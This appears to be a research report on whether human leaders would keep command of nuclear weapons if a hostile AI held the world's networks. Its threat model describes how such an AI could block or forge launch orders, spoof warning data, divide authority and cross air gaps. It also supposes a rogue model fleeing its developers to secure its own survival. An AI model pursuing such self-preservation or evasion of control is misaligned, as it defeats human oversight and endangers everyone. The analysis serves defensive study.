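# Would humans keep command of nuclear weapons if a hostile AI held digital infrastructure?

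## The scenario, the nuclear command system, and four ways to lose control of it

A small number of national leaders command the world's nuclear weapons through sensors, command posts, aircraft and communication links, many of which depend on computers. Would those leaders still be in command if a hostile AI ran much of the world's computing, telecommunications and satellites? A hostile AI here means an AI system, or many copies of one, acting against human control.

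The question arises because some writers on AI takeover name nuclear weapons as humans' last means of destroying what the AI runs on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers detonating warheads high above the ground. Each explosion would produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids, and enough pulses might cripple the AI's hardware. Vermeer judges the option highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances. It is possible only if someone can still order dozens of detonations and have crews carry them out.

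Command of nuclear weapons also matters for deterrence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes increasingly severe emergency measures against an AI, ending with a shutdown of power and production that would do catastrophic harm to people. It argues that an AI considering a takeover would face more uncertainty if such measures were credible. A nuclear threat that leaders could not carry out would add little to that uncertainty, at least if the AI knew they could not.

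### What the scenario assumes

The AI is roughly human-level. It need not be smarter than the best human specialists, but many copies of it work at the same time. It holds civilian digital infrastructure, meaning it can run, alter or switch off networks, data centres and satellites while keeping their owners out. The scenario leaves open whether it also holds military networks, because that is a large part of the question.

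This scenario assumes a human-level AI because an opponent of unlimited ability would defeat every safeguard by definition, leaving nothing to investigate. Against a human-level opponent, the record of human intruders, engineers and auditors is some guide. If an AI of this kind could break human command, a more capable one presumably could too, but a finding that command would survive would not necessarily hold against a more capable AI. A weaker reason for the assumption is that an AI might stay at human level. A forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, describes one speculative way this could happen. A model that has turned against its developers decides that designing its own successor is too risky, because it would first have to work out, in secret, how to make the successor share its goals. It flees and tries to secure its own survival instead.

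Gruetzemacher's classification uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. It then separates accidental cases, such as many interacting systems outpacing human oversight, from adversarial ones, in which an AI tries to undermine human control. The scenario here is adversarial, which makes it harder than an ordinary disaster, because a backup that would survive a random fault may not survive an opponent who is looking for it. It also belongs among the extremely costly cases, at least for anyone who hopes that nuclear weapons would help, because it would matter much less who still held the launch codes if regaining control were impossible.

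Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive and function without human maintainers. The scenario does not require this. An AI that still needs people to run power stations and replace parts has a reason to avoid nuclear war, and to stop humans from starting one, for as long as it needs them.

Governments have no experience of such an event, but some people have simulated its early stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An exercise like this can show how advisers reason under pressure, but not whether a submarine would receive its orders. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*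 (2025) that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole US nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis. Evidence about the scenario therefore has to come from the system's individual parts and its history.

### What nuclear command consists of

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, command posts and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do, and direct nuclear forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its purpose as letting the president make nuclear decisions that are both informed and executable. The president therefore needs both an accurate picture of events and working communications.

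US doctrine, as Shanahan explains, distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority, from NC3, the means through which that authority takes effect. Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons, and in the United States it belongs to the president alone. A hostile AI could never acquire that right, but it could interfere with NC3 or imitate the person who holds the right.

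The Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the last formal review of its kind, lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon decided this year to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of another posture review. The functions are easiest to follow in the order they would be used during a missile attack.

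The first function is detection, warning and attack characterisation. Infrared satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places including Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it. Another system combines the data and assesses whether an attack is under way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this system follows a rule called dual phenomenology, which means it draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.

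Next, in adaptive planning, military staffs prepare options for using nuclear weapons and revise them as events change. US Strategic Command, headquartered in Omaha, Nebraska, is responsible for giving the president those options in a crisis.

Leaders then have to talk to one another, which the review calls decision-making conferencing. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the main hub. If an attack destroyed the centres on the ground, the president and the secretary of defense could work from the E-4B, a Boeing 747 converted into a flying command post.

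The fourth function is receiving and carrying out presidential orders. An order goes out as an emergency action message, a short coded message to the forces. Strategic Command's operations centre can send it to missile silos, bombers and submarines. A second aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can also launch land-based missiles from the air. The links include secure phone lines, undersea cables, radio, and a group of satellites hardened against attack.

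The last function, the management and direction of forces, covers the daily work of assigning, training and maintaining crews and weapons. It also includes the ability to call off a strike, without which a leader would have only partial command. The Defense Department's statement of NC3's purpose, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, mentions the "termination" of nuclear operations alongside their authorised use.

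The nuclear command system was assembled piece by piece over decades. Cortino and Murphy trace it to the 1950s, when the United States and Canada built a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. Missile-warning radars followed in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s, and the last significant upgrade came in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, divided among several military services and commands. It also reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Because the system is so fragmented, an intruder would have many possible entry points but no single point from which to control all of it.

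Even the figure of 250 leaves out a good deal. Shanahan points to ordinary military networks, sensors and platforms that feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise but are not counted as part of it. Cortino and Murphy note that NC3's communications use commercial as well as government infrastructure. In the scenario, the AI therefore holds some of NC3 but not all of it.

### Positive and negative control

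A nuclear command system must provide both positive control, the assurance that weapons will be used when the proper authority orders it, and negative control, the assurance that they will not be used without such an order. Specialists often call the pair "always/never". Lindsay (2020) connects positive control to deterrence, because a state cannot credibly threaten to use weapons that might not work when it needs them.

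Strategic Command treats positive control as measurable. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the command's testing rules call for an estimate of the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and then do everything necessary to commit the weapon. The tests run from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon. The estimate's reliability depends on the test conditions, and no one has run the test with a hostile AI controlling the telephone network.

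The best-known device for negative control is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, notes that these locks are hard but not impossible to bypass, and that their designers meant them to delay unauthorised use rather than prevent it forever.

The two kinds of control conflict because each extra condition on a launch makes both wrongful and rightful launches less likely. In an example with invented numbers, a weapon works only if its crew receives both an order and an unlocking code, and each gets through 95 times in 100. If the two are independent, a genuine launch succeeds about 90 times in 100. An intruder who could fake the order once in 100 attempts, and the code once in 100, would manage both once in 10,000. Removing the code would raise the success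 rate of genuine launches to 95 in 100, but it would also raise the intruder's to 1 in 100.

The multiplication is valid only if the order and the code are independent. If both travel over one network, whoever controls that network, such as the hostile AI in this scenario, may be able to block or fake both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or intruder disables several protections that were supposed to be separate.

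States also have to decide what their forces should do when orders stop arriving. Narang calls a system assertive if it favours negative control, so that weapons stay unused when no orders arrive. A delegative system favours positive control and lets those holding the weapons use them if the leadership is dead or out of reach. Engineers call these approaches "fail-safe" and "fail-deadly". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the United States had to balance the two from the late 1950s onward, as bombers on alert, land-based missiles and missile submarines entered service within a few years of one another. The balance a force strikes matters a great deal if a hostile AI can cut its communications at will.

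### Four failures

People who worry about "losing control" of nuclear weapons to an AI may have any of four quite different events in mind:

- Unauthorised launch: the AI fires weapons, or gets crews to fire them, when no leader has decided to.
- Blocked launch: leaders decide to use weapons and the AI prevents it.
- Deception: leaders keep full command of their forces, but the AI misleads them into launching or into holding back.
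- Divided authority: people who cannot reach one another each believe that they are in charge, or that someone else is.

Earlier work on hacking makes some of the same distinctions. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a 2018 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, treats a launch on false warning and the unauthorised use of a weapon as separate results of a cyberattack. Its companion page, *Developing Options to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*, names the interruption of critical communications and the manipulation of warning systems as threats. The cases that follow are hypothetical.

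An unauthorised launch is a failure of negative control. It would happen if a missile crew obeyed an order that passed every check the crew could make but that the president had never given. US policy is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, and Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Such policies make it less likely that governments would install an AI in these systems themselves, but they do not stop an AI from breaking in or forging a message.

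In a blocked launch, the president and a few advisers agree to use a HEMP against the regions where the AI has its data centres. The order leaves the command post, but no silo, submarine or bomber receives it, and nobody at the post can tell whether it arrived. This is a failure of positive control, and the failure that most directly defeats the idea of nuclear weapons as a last resort.

Deception is different because both kinds of control can work perfectly while it happens. Suppose warning displays show forty missiles rising from Russia. None has been launched, but the president believes the displays and orders a reply, which the forces carry out as instructed. Futter, writing for the Royal United Services Institute in London, quotes a commission that raised this old worry, asking whether outsiders could spoof early-warning networks by feeding them false signals that operators would believe.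 Deception can also cause inaction. Leaders ready to strike the AI's hardware might wait because they receive convincing false reports that engineers have already contained it.

The AI might not have to touch a nuclear system to do this. Shanahan warns of fabricated audio or video of political and military leaders, and of errors in adjacent intelligence systems that give decision-makers false confidence in what they know. Destroying their confidence would serve an AI just as well. NTI's 2018 report lists lost confidence in the deterrent among the dangers of a cyberattack, and leaders who no longer trust any of their screens may do nothing even if most of the screens are accurate.

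Authority could be divided if a president's shelter lost communications and the secretary of defense, aboard an aircraft, concluded that the president had been killed and took orders from the vice president. An hour later, the shelter regains one radio link, and the president sends an order that contradicts the vice president's. Some forces receive the president's order and others the vice president's, though everyone is acting in good faith. Positive and negative control both presuppose that it is clear who the proper authority is, but here two people appear to hold that role.

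Leaders' control over nuclear weapons can weaken without any sabotage. Hays recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, members of President Kennedy's advisory committee felt at times that they were losing operational control of US nuclear forces. Historians later learned that air force commanders had authorised aggressive flights of nuclear-armed bombers near Soviet borders without explicit presidential approval. Concern over such episodes helped bring about the coded locks.

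### How one safeguard weakens another

The failures need to be separated because the same precautions don't guard against all of them. The simplest example is the coded lock, which helps prevent an unauthorised launch but gives an AI that wants to block a launch one more thing to withhold. Britain has chosen differently for its Trident missile submarines. Narang notes that each one carries all the information necessary to launch. An AI would therefore not disarm them by cutting every link to London, but Britain has to trust its crews and their procedures to prevent a launch that no one in London wants.

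Pre-delegation, which authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with leaders, is a remedy for blocked orders, but it has a similar drawback. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that systems which let lower-level commanders use weapons early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line. Arceneaux is writing about crises between states. A hostile AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because it might be able to trigger the delegated authority by cutting commanders off from leaders, without forging an order.

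Warning systems involve the same sort of trade-off. Requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack protects leaders from a false alarm in one of them. But if an AI blinded the satellites during a real attack, leaders would have only radar data, and if they had learned to distrust a single source, they might wait too long. Similarly, a command post that disconnects from outside networks is safer from false messages, but the people inside can no longer confer with anyone they could reach only through those networks, which is how authority becomes divided.

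An AI that interfered with nuclear command would face trade-offs. Jones (2019), in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, concludes that a state trying to deny another the use of its nuclear forces might limit the damage from a coming strike but could also trigger unexpected actions by those forces. An AI that cut a country's nuclear communications to prevent a launch might likewise provoke one.

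### What outsiders can know

Public evidence is richest for the United States, where Congress holds hearings, auditors publish reports and retired officers write articles. It is thinner for Britain and Russia, and very thin for the other nuclear powers. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) summarise a workshop of fifty specialists in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*. They write that the command systems of the nine nuclear states differ in technology, governance and culture, and have no common standard of performance. China, for instance, is adding new technology to a much simpler system than the American one. Most researchers study these systems from outside and make only modest claims because so much is secret.

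Analysts often infer a country's command system from its nuclear strategy without observing the system itself, as Narang admits doing. The details on North Korea in Narang's paper include a rumour that the country once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command. There may also be less public information about the American system in future. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, Colby (2026) said that the Pentagon means to be more careful about what it discloses, as it was during the Cold War.

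This unevenness matters more because an AI that held the world's networks would confront all nine countries' command systems at once. Human leaders might keep some nuclear option if only the most robust system survived, but preventing an unauthorised launch, or a launch on false warning, would require all nine to withstand the attack, including those about which the public knows almost nothing.

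## How far nuclear command depends on digital systems an AI might hold

An AI that held the world's civilian networks would weaken nuclear command only as far as nuclear command depends on them. A function depends on a system if losing the system would make the function stop, slow down or become untrustworthy. A command post with no electricity stops. A planning staff cut off from its databases can keep working from paper, but slowly. A warning centre may run at full speed on data that an intruder has altered, in which case its operators would be wrong to trust it.

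Backups protect against a loss of power better than they protect against false information. A generator can fully replace a failed power grid, because one supply of electricity is as good as another. But when a main display and a backup display disagree, someone still has to work out which is right. An AI that kept a network running but altered the data it carried could therefore do harm that an outage could not.

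US planners have long had to prepare for outages. The Congressional Research Service says nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must work at all times, including during and after an attack on the United States. Such an attack could destroy much of the power grid and the telephone system. Cold War planners had less reason to prepare for a telephone system that still worked but was under someone else's control.

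### Five layers of infrastructure

The systems an AI might hold fall into five layers, which run from the public internet to equipment that serves nuclear command alone.

The outermost layer is the public internet and commercial cloud computing. An emergency action message can go out by military radio and satellite without either, but the decision to send one might depend on them. Leaders considering a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) strike would want to know where the AI was running, which power stations fed those sites and whether engineers were close to containing it. Missile-warning satellites cannot provide this information, and most of it would have to come from companies, utilities and civilian agencies, over networks that the AI holds. Couriers, face-to-face meetings and military reconnaissance could replace some of that traffic, but they would take hours or days.

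Telephone carriers and the power grid make up the next layer. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* lists land lines, satellite links, radars and radios as parts of the American system. Senior civilian and military leaders talk over a secure voice system called the Defense Red Switch Network. Even a dedicated line may run through a telephone company's cables and buildings. If the encryption held, an AI that controlled the company could cut off a call but could not listen to it or change it. Conferences are the most exposed to such a cutoff because people in several places must be able to talk to each other, whereas an order can travel one way by radio.

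Command posts and missile sites have generators and batteries for when the grid fails, but the generators need fuel, and the civilian firms that deliver it use computers to take orders and plan routes. The command aircraft can take over from posts on the ground, but Hays points out that they rely on air bases and in-flight refuelling. These substitutes would probably be enough for a crisis of hours or days, but an AI takeover might last for months.

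Commercial and navigation satellites form a third layer. Hays notes that the detectors that report nuclear explosions around the world are mainly on GPS satellites. After a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), leaders might depend on those detectors to learn whether a nuclear weapon had gone off. Aircraft and ships also use GPS to find their position, although American ballistic missiles can steer with their own instruments. The US Space Force operates GPS, so an AI that held every commercial satellite would not automatically hold GPS too. The military also has its own protected communications satellites, the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) group, which are designed to resist jamming.

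Nuclear command also depends on ordinary military networks. Radars on warships and at missile-defence batteries abroad supply tracking data that can supplement the main warning radars. Planning staffs rely on these networks for reports on the condition of their own forces, and maintenance crews rely on them to get spare parts. Losing the networks would mostly slow nuclear command down, since the main radars and the existing war plans would remain. Corrupted data would be more serious, because an error in an ordinary intelligence system could reach a nuclear planner who did not know where it came from.

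The innermost layer is dedicated NC3, which consists of warning satellites, large radars, command posts and aircraft, protected satellites, and the radio transmitters that reach submarines. Every function depends on this layer, and if one part fails, only other parts of the layer can replace it. For example, the alternatives to the Pentagon's command centre include the aircraft and a bunker at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. Hays warns that many important sites are clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, so one well-aimed attack or even a natural disaster could affect several at once.

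The innermost layer of nuclear command is hard to separate from the others in practice. The Pentagon formally certified the AEHF satellites for nuclear use, but according to Hays they mostly carry conventional military traffic, so many users with no nuclear role presumably have terminals for them.

Together, the layers suggest that leaders depend on civilian systems much more to decide whether to launch than to send the order. An AI confined to civilian infrastructure would most influence what leaders knew and whom they could consult. To stop a launch order reliably, it would need to get into the dedicated layer, and whether it could is a separate question.

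### Counting the systems

Published counts of the American systems vary. The estimate of 250 mentioned earlier dates from January 2026, while the Congressional Research Service cited 204 in May 2025. The Pentagon is unlikely to have fielded 46 new nuclear command systems in eight months, so the change probably reflects a different way of counting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants spoke of more than 200 "programs of record", the Pentagon's term for acquisition projects with their own line in the budget.

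The Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems, by Shanahan's count. *GAO*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article about an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, puts the service's share at 70 percent. The Air Force manages 62 component systems together as a single "weapon system", the article reports. These totals also leave out the ordinary military systems that feed nuclear command.

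Comparisons between countries are harder still. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition covers a whole set of infrastructures.

Having many systems can make command sturdier or more fragile, depending on how they connect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five radio systems works nine times in ten. If any one of them can deliver an order, the order gets through 99,999 times in 100,000. If the order has to pass through all five in turn, it gets through about 59 times in 100. Neither figure would hold if all five ran the same software, because one intruder could then disable them all at once. Outsiders can therefore learn little about safety from a count of 250 systems, because they don't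 know which systems can replace one another and which share parts.

### What modernisation changes

Engineers built much of NC3 with analog technology, and the Pentagon is only now replacing it with digital equipment. Hays expects the change to make NC3 faster and more resilient but also to introduce new weaknesses. Some of the worst may arise where old and new equipment connect, because an old system that was hard to reach from outside can become reachable through the digital one.

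An infrared warning satellite is useful only if computers on the ground can turn its signals into a report of a launch. The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) programme is overhauling the ground systems for the next generation of these satellites, partly to make warning more resilient and partly to improve data fusion, the merging of data from several sensors into one picture. Hays observes that ground systems like FORGE are growing more complex and doing more to connect different networks. Fusion should give operators a better picture, but they will also depend more on the software that produces it, and a fault in that software could affect what they see from every satellite.

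The Pentagon is adding many smaller warning satellites, in several orbits, to the present large ones, which General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". A larger group is much harder to shoot down, but it gives less protection against attacks on software, at least if the satellites run the same code. Many of the newer satellites also lack the older ones' certification, a formal test that a system will do exactly what nuclear command requires, even under attack. Hays asks how much weight a president's advisers should give to data from uncertified sensors.

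Evolved Strategic Satcom, a satellite communications system, is due to replace the AEHF satellites by the 2030s. The Space Force awarded a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites in July 2025. The system's modular design and open architecture let engineers swap parts that meet published standards, which makes repairs and security updates easier. The design may also bring in more suppliers, each of which would have to keep intruders out of its own computers.

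The Pentagon is looking for new suppliers. Strategic Command has invited businesses and universities to join a research alliance on nuclear command, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of a roundtable held that February, mentions proposals to include commercial systems in future NC3. If the Pentagon adopted these proposals, an AI that took over civilian infrastructure might also take over some of the equipment used for nuclear command.

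The largest change may come from a Pentagon plan outside the nuclear programmes, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). It would connect selected forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace so that commanders can share data quickly. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) contrasts this with "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst receives information from one system and types it into another. The plan concerns conventional operations, but Hays writes that the modernised NC3 has to fit in with it.

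An analyst who retypes data from one system into another is slow and makes errors, but is also an accidental barrier. Malicious code does not pass through a person at a keyboard, and someone who reads each figure may notice when one is absurd. Automatic connections would remove that barrier unless engineers deliberately built another. If a hostile AI seized ordinary military networks, it might find them only loosely connected to nuclear command in 2026 but much more closely connected in the 2030s.

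### AI that governments install themselves

Computers have sorted warning data since the 1950s, when an American air-defence network used them to track bombers on radar. By the 1970s, warning satellites were using automatic methods to tell a missile's heat from the background. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop report calls programs that follow fixed rules "classic AI" and says they already merge early-warning data from several command centres. Its participants considered AI to be inside nuclear command already, while Shanahan saw no evidence later that year that any state intended to integrate it directly. The report's use of the term helps explain this difference, since they may have been talking about different technologies.

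Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, arrived more recently. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to pick out objects that are likely to be missiles, so that operators have fewer false tracks to examine. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adopts commercial technology, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Human operators still interpret the warnings.

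Major General Ty Neuman, then responsible for plans at the Air Force command that runs bombers and land-based missiles, proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for signals from the decision-maker to the forces. This would bring AI closer to the launch order itself. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Neuman argued at a military conference that signals in a future network will travel along many paths, some of which an enemy may have compromised, and that a human operator will not be able to tell which path is safest.

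Under this proposal the president would still make the decision and crews would still carry it out, but the order would depend on an AI to reach them. If a hostile AI corrupted that system, the order might never arrive. Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, arguing that an AI is only as good as its data and that people must make sure the transmitted data is right. A human can compare the message sent with the message received but, by Neuman's own account, cannot judge the route. The comparison would catch an altered order, but it might not reveal a missing one until too late.

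Hays rates this kind of automation as a medium risk, lower than letting AI launch weapons. One danger Hays lists is that software that rearranges communication paths could accidentally leave out key decision-makers, so that authority in effect passes to the people who remain connected. A software error could therefore cause the divided authority described earlier, even without any enemy action.

By late 2026 the more ambitious ideas had made little progress in the United States. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They said work continued on cybersecurity for NC3. Participants in the 2025 workshop also thought that much of the American system was too old to run current AI.

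AI has moved faster into the work around nuclear command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives the example of Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform to support strategic decisions. One of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. A tool that is right 78 percent of the time can be useful to an analyst, but a few more wrong predictions planted by an intruder would not stand out among 7,000.

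### Promises of human control

Governments have answered worries about nuclear AI mainly by promising that people will stay in charge. In its 2022 posture review, the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop, and General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the pledge to the Senate in March 2025. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, although Shanahan notes that it does not mention AI.

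In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, in a non-binding statement, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, only Russia has not made a similar promise. *Nukes and AI*, Schneider's interview with two former US arms control officials, presents the agreement as only a starting point. A wider effort by the State Department achieved less. Its draft declaration on military AI included a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

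In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress also stated a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as Hays quotes it. The section names three safeguards: the way weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision. It is more relevant to a hostile AI than most of the promises because it covers validation, which an AI would have to defeat to forge an order. The section sets no technical standard for judging whether a system complies.

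Su and colleagues find a similar gap among states, which broadly agree that humans should keep control but have not defined which actions this principle covers. A government could let AI assemble all the evidence, leave the final decision to its leader, and truthfully say that a human had decided.

Governments' promises not to delegate nuclear launches to machines are probably sincere. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to do so. It says elected leaders would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is good evidence about what governments want, but a hostile AI would act without waiting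 for a government to delegate control.

The promises still offer some protection against a hostile AI. If a launch requires people to turn keys and check codes, an AI that seizes the computers cannot fire the weapons by itself and has to deceive the crews. This makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it doesn't help a president whose order never reaches the crews. On paper, the American pledge protects against deception better than the agreement with China does, because it covers informing the president as well as the decision itself. However, a person watching a screen full of false data still counts as being in the loop.

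### A way in or a defence?

Analysts disagree about whether AI components would make nuclear command easier or harder for a hostile AI to attack. Hays makes a good case that they add a way in, because every component is another target and AI components have weaknesses that older software lacks. An enemy can tamper with a model's training data, which is called data poisoning, or feed the model inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. Some participants in the 2025 workshop worried about autonomous agents taking over the system, and one idea raised there was that such an agent could prevent a nuclear launch.

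Private companies build the most capable AI models, so a government that wanted one for nuclear command would probably buy or adapt a company's model. If the hostile AI came from the same company, the model inside NC3 might be closely related to it, with the same hidden flaws and perhaps the same aims. An air gap would keep the hostile AI from reaching the model inside NC3 but would not make that model trustworthy.

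There is also a strong case for using AI as a defence. Human defenders alone might not notice in time if many copies of a human-level AI were probing a network around the clock. Hays suggests that AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and restore communications faster than people can. Agahi describes AI that monitors sensors for unusual readings and could tell operators that a warning comes from faulty equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report lists finding cyber vulnerabilities among the lower-risk uses of AI worth pursuing.

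How far nuclear command depends on an AI is largely determined by whether the AI stays in the system. A model that searches a copy of NC3 software for flaws can do its work years before a crisis. Engineers then check its findings, make the repairs and disconnect it, so nuclear command is better defended without depending on the model. A model that routes orders or merges warning data, however, has to be running during an attack, and losing it would affect that function. Hays proposes to reduce this danger with three independent AI systems, one for daily use and two kept in isolation to check its advice during an alert. This would catch a fault in one system but would be of little use if all three were built from the same commercial model, so a buyer would have to examine what each was built from as well as how they are connected.

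There is no agreed way yet to decide where AI belongs in nuclear command, and participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no US guidance or metrics for doing so. Hays proposes a national authority to certify any AI meant for nuclear command and to repeat the tests whenever a model changes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct independent, periodic reviews of its nuclear weapons and related systems, known as fail-safe reviews, and to extend them to AI. It warns that older reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can confirm this, which may not be true of AI.

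These reviews would be valuable even if no AI ever turned hostile. But their stated purpose is to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use, so they deal mainly with negative control. A system could pass such a review even if an AI could stop every order from leaving it. To test for this, reviewers would also have to run an exercise with each AI component and the outside networks switched off, and check whether an order still reached the crews.

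## Whether a hostile AI could get into protected nuclear networks

An AI that ran the world's telephone companies and data centres would still be outside the dedicated networks used for nuclear command. To interfere with those networks from inside, it would have to get code, or a person acting for it, past barriers that governments built to keep out each other's spies.

The harm a hostile AI could do after breaking in would depend on which system it had reached. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues in a commentary that no one can hack American nuclear weapons directly, because they are not on a network, but that an AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. An intruder in a base's power controls could cause a blackout, for which the base has generators, but one in the equipment that checks an order's codes could do far more harm. A report that someone has broken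 into "military networks" therefore means little unless it identifies the networks.

### What an air gap does

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. On an ordinary network, an intruder works by trial and error, sending a command, seeing the result and adjusting the next one. An air gap makes this impossible, or at least very slow. Code that crosses the gap has to carry all its instructions with it, and the sender may never learn whether it arrived. A hostile AI would lose much of its advantage, because running thousands of fast copies of itself helps little if each attempt takes weeks and returns no information.

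But no system in use stays completely sealed. Someone has to carry in software updates on a disc or a drive. Suppliers deliver new parts with code already on them, and maintenance crews plug in their own test equipment. Outsiders can also bribe, threaten or fool the people who have access. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) lists USB devices and compact discs among the ways into air-gapped weapon systems. It also cites radio and radar receivers, which must accept outside signals to work. Blocking all incoming signals would keep intruders out of a missile crew's systems, but the crew could then no longer receive the president's orders.

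Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack across an air gap. It got into the control computers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, probably on portable drives. It then changed the speed of the spinning centrifuges that enrich the uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, cites Stuxnet as a sign that cyberattacks had moved from spying and disruption to destruction.

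Stuxnet also shows how hard such an attack is. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which had years to prepare, and The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the code on centrifuges of the kind Iran used. Iran lost perhaps a thousand machines, replaced them and went on enriching. The code also spread to computers far from Natanz, where outsiders could study it. Stuxnet's makers had an easier task in one respect, because the enrichment plant ran every day and they could damage it on any day, while an AI trying to stop a nuclear order would need its code to work at one particular hour.

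### What official reviewers found

James Gosler, who worked for many years at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, remarked that no one could any longer declare a complex system run by a microcontroller (a small computer on a chip) free of vulnerabilities. One reason is the number of states such a system can be in. A machine can test all of the roughly one million settings of a device with 20 on-off switches, but a chip with only 200 bits of memory has more than 10^60 possible states, far too many to test. Engineers can still prove some things about some programs, but a long search that finds no flaw does not show that none exists. Gosler's remark does not mean that an enemy can find and reach a flaw in every system.

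For the 2013 study, Gosler co-chaired a 24-member task force that heard more than 50 briefings over 18 months. The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two use publicly known flaws, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. Attackers in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems, for instance through the supply chain. In 2013 only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could do this.

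The board's main finding about nuclear forces was that the military had not assessed most of its nuclear systems from end to end against a top-tier cyberattack, although it regularly checked that they were reliable and ready. An Air Force study in 2007 had covered only part of the question for land-based missiles. Ordinary military networks had a worse record. An infected flash drive had compromised classified networks in 2008. In exercises, small teams of friendly hackers using tools from the internet caused so much disruption that organisers typically had to restart without the hackers.

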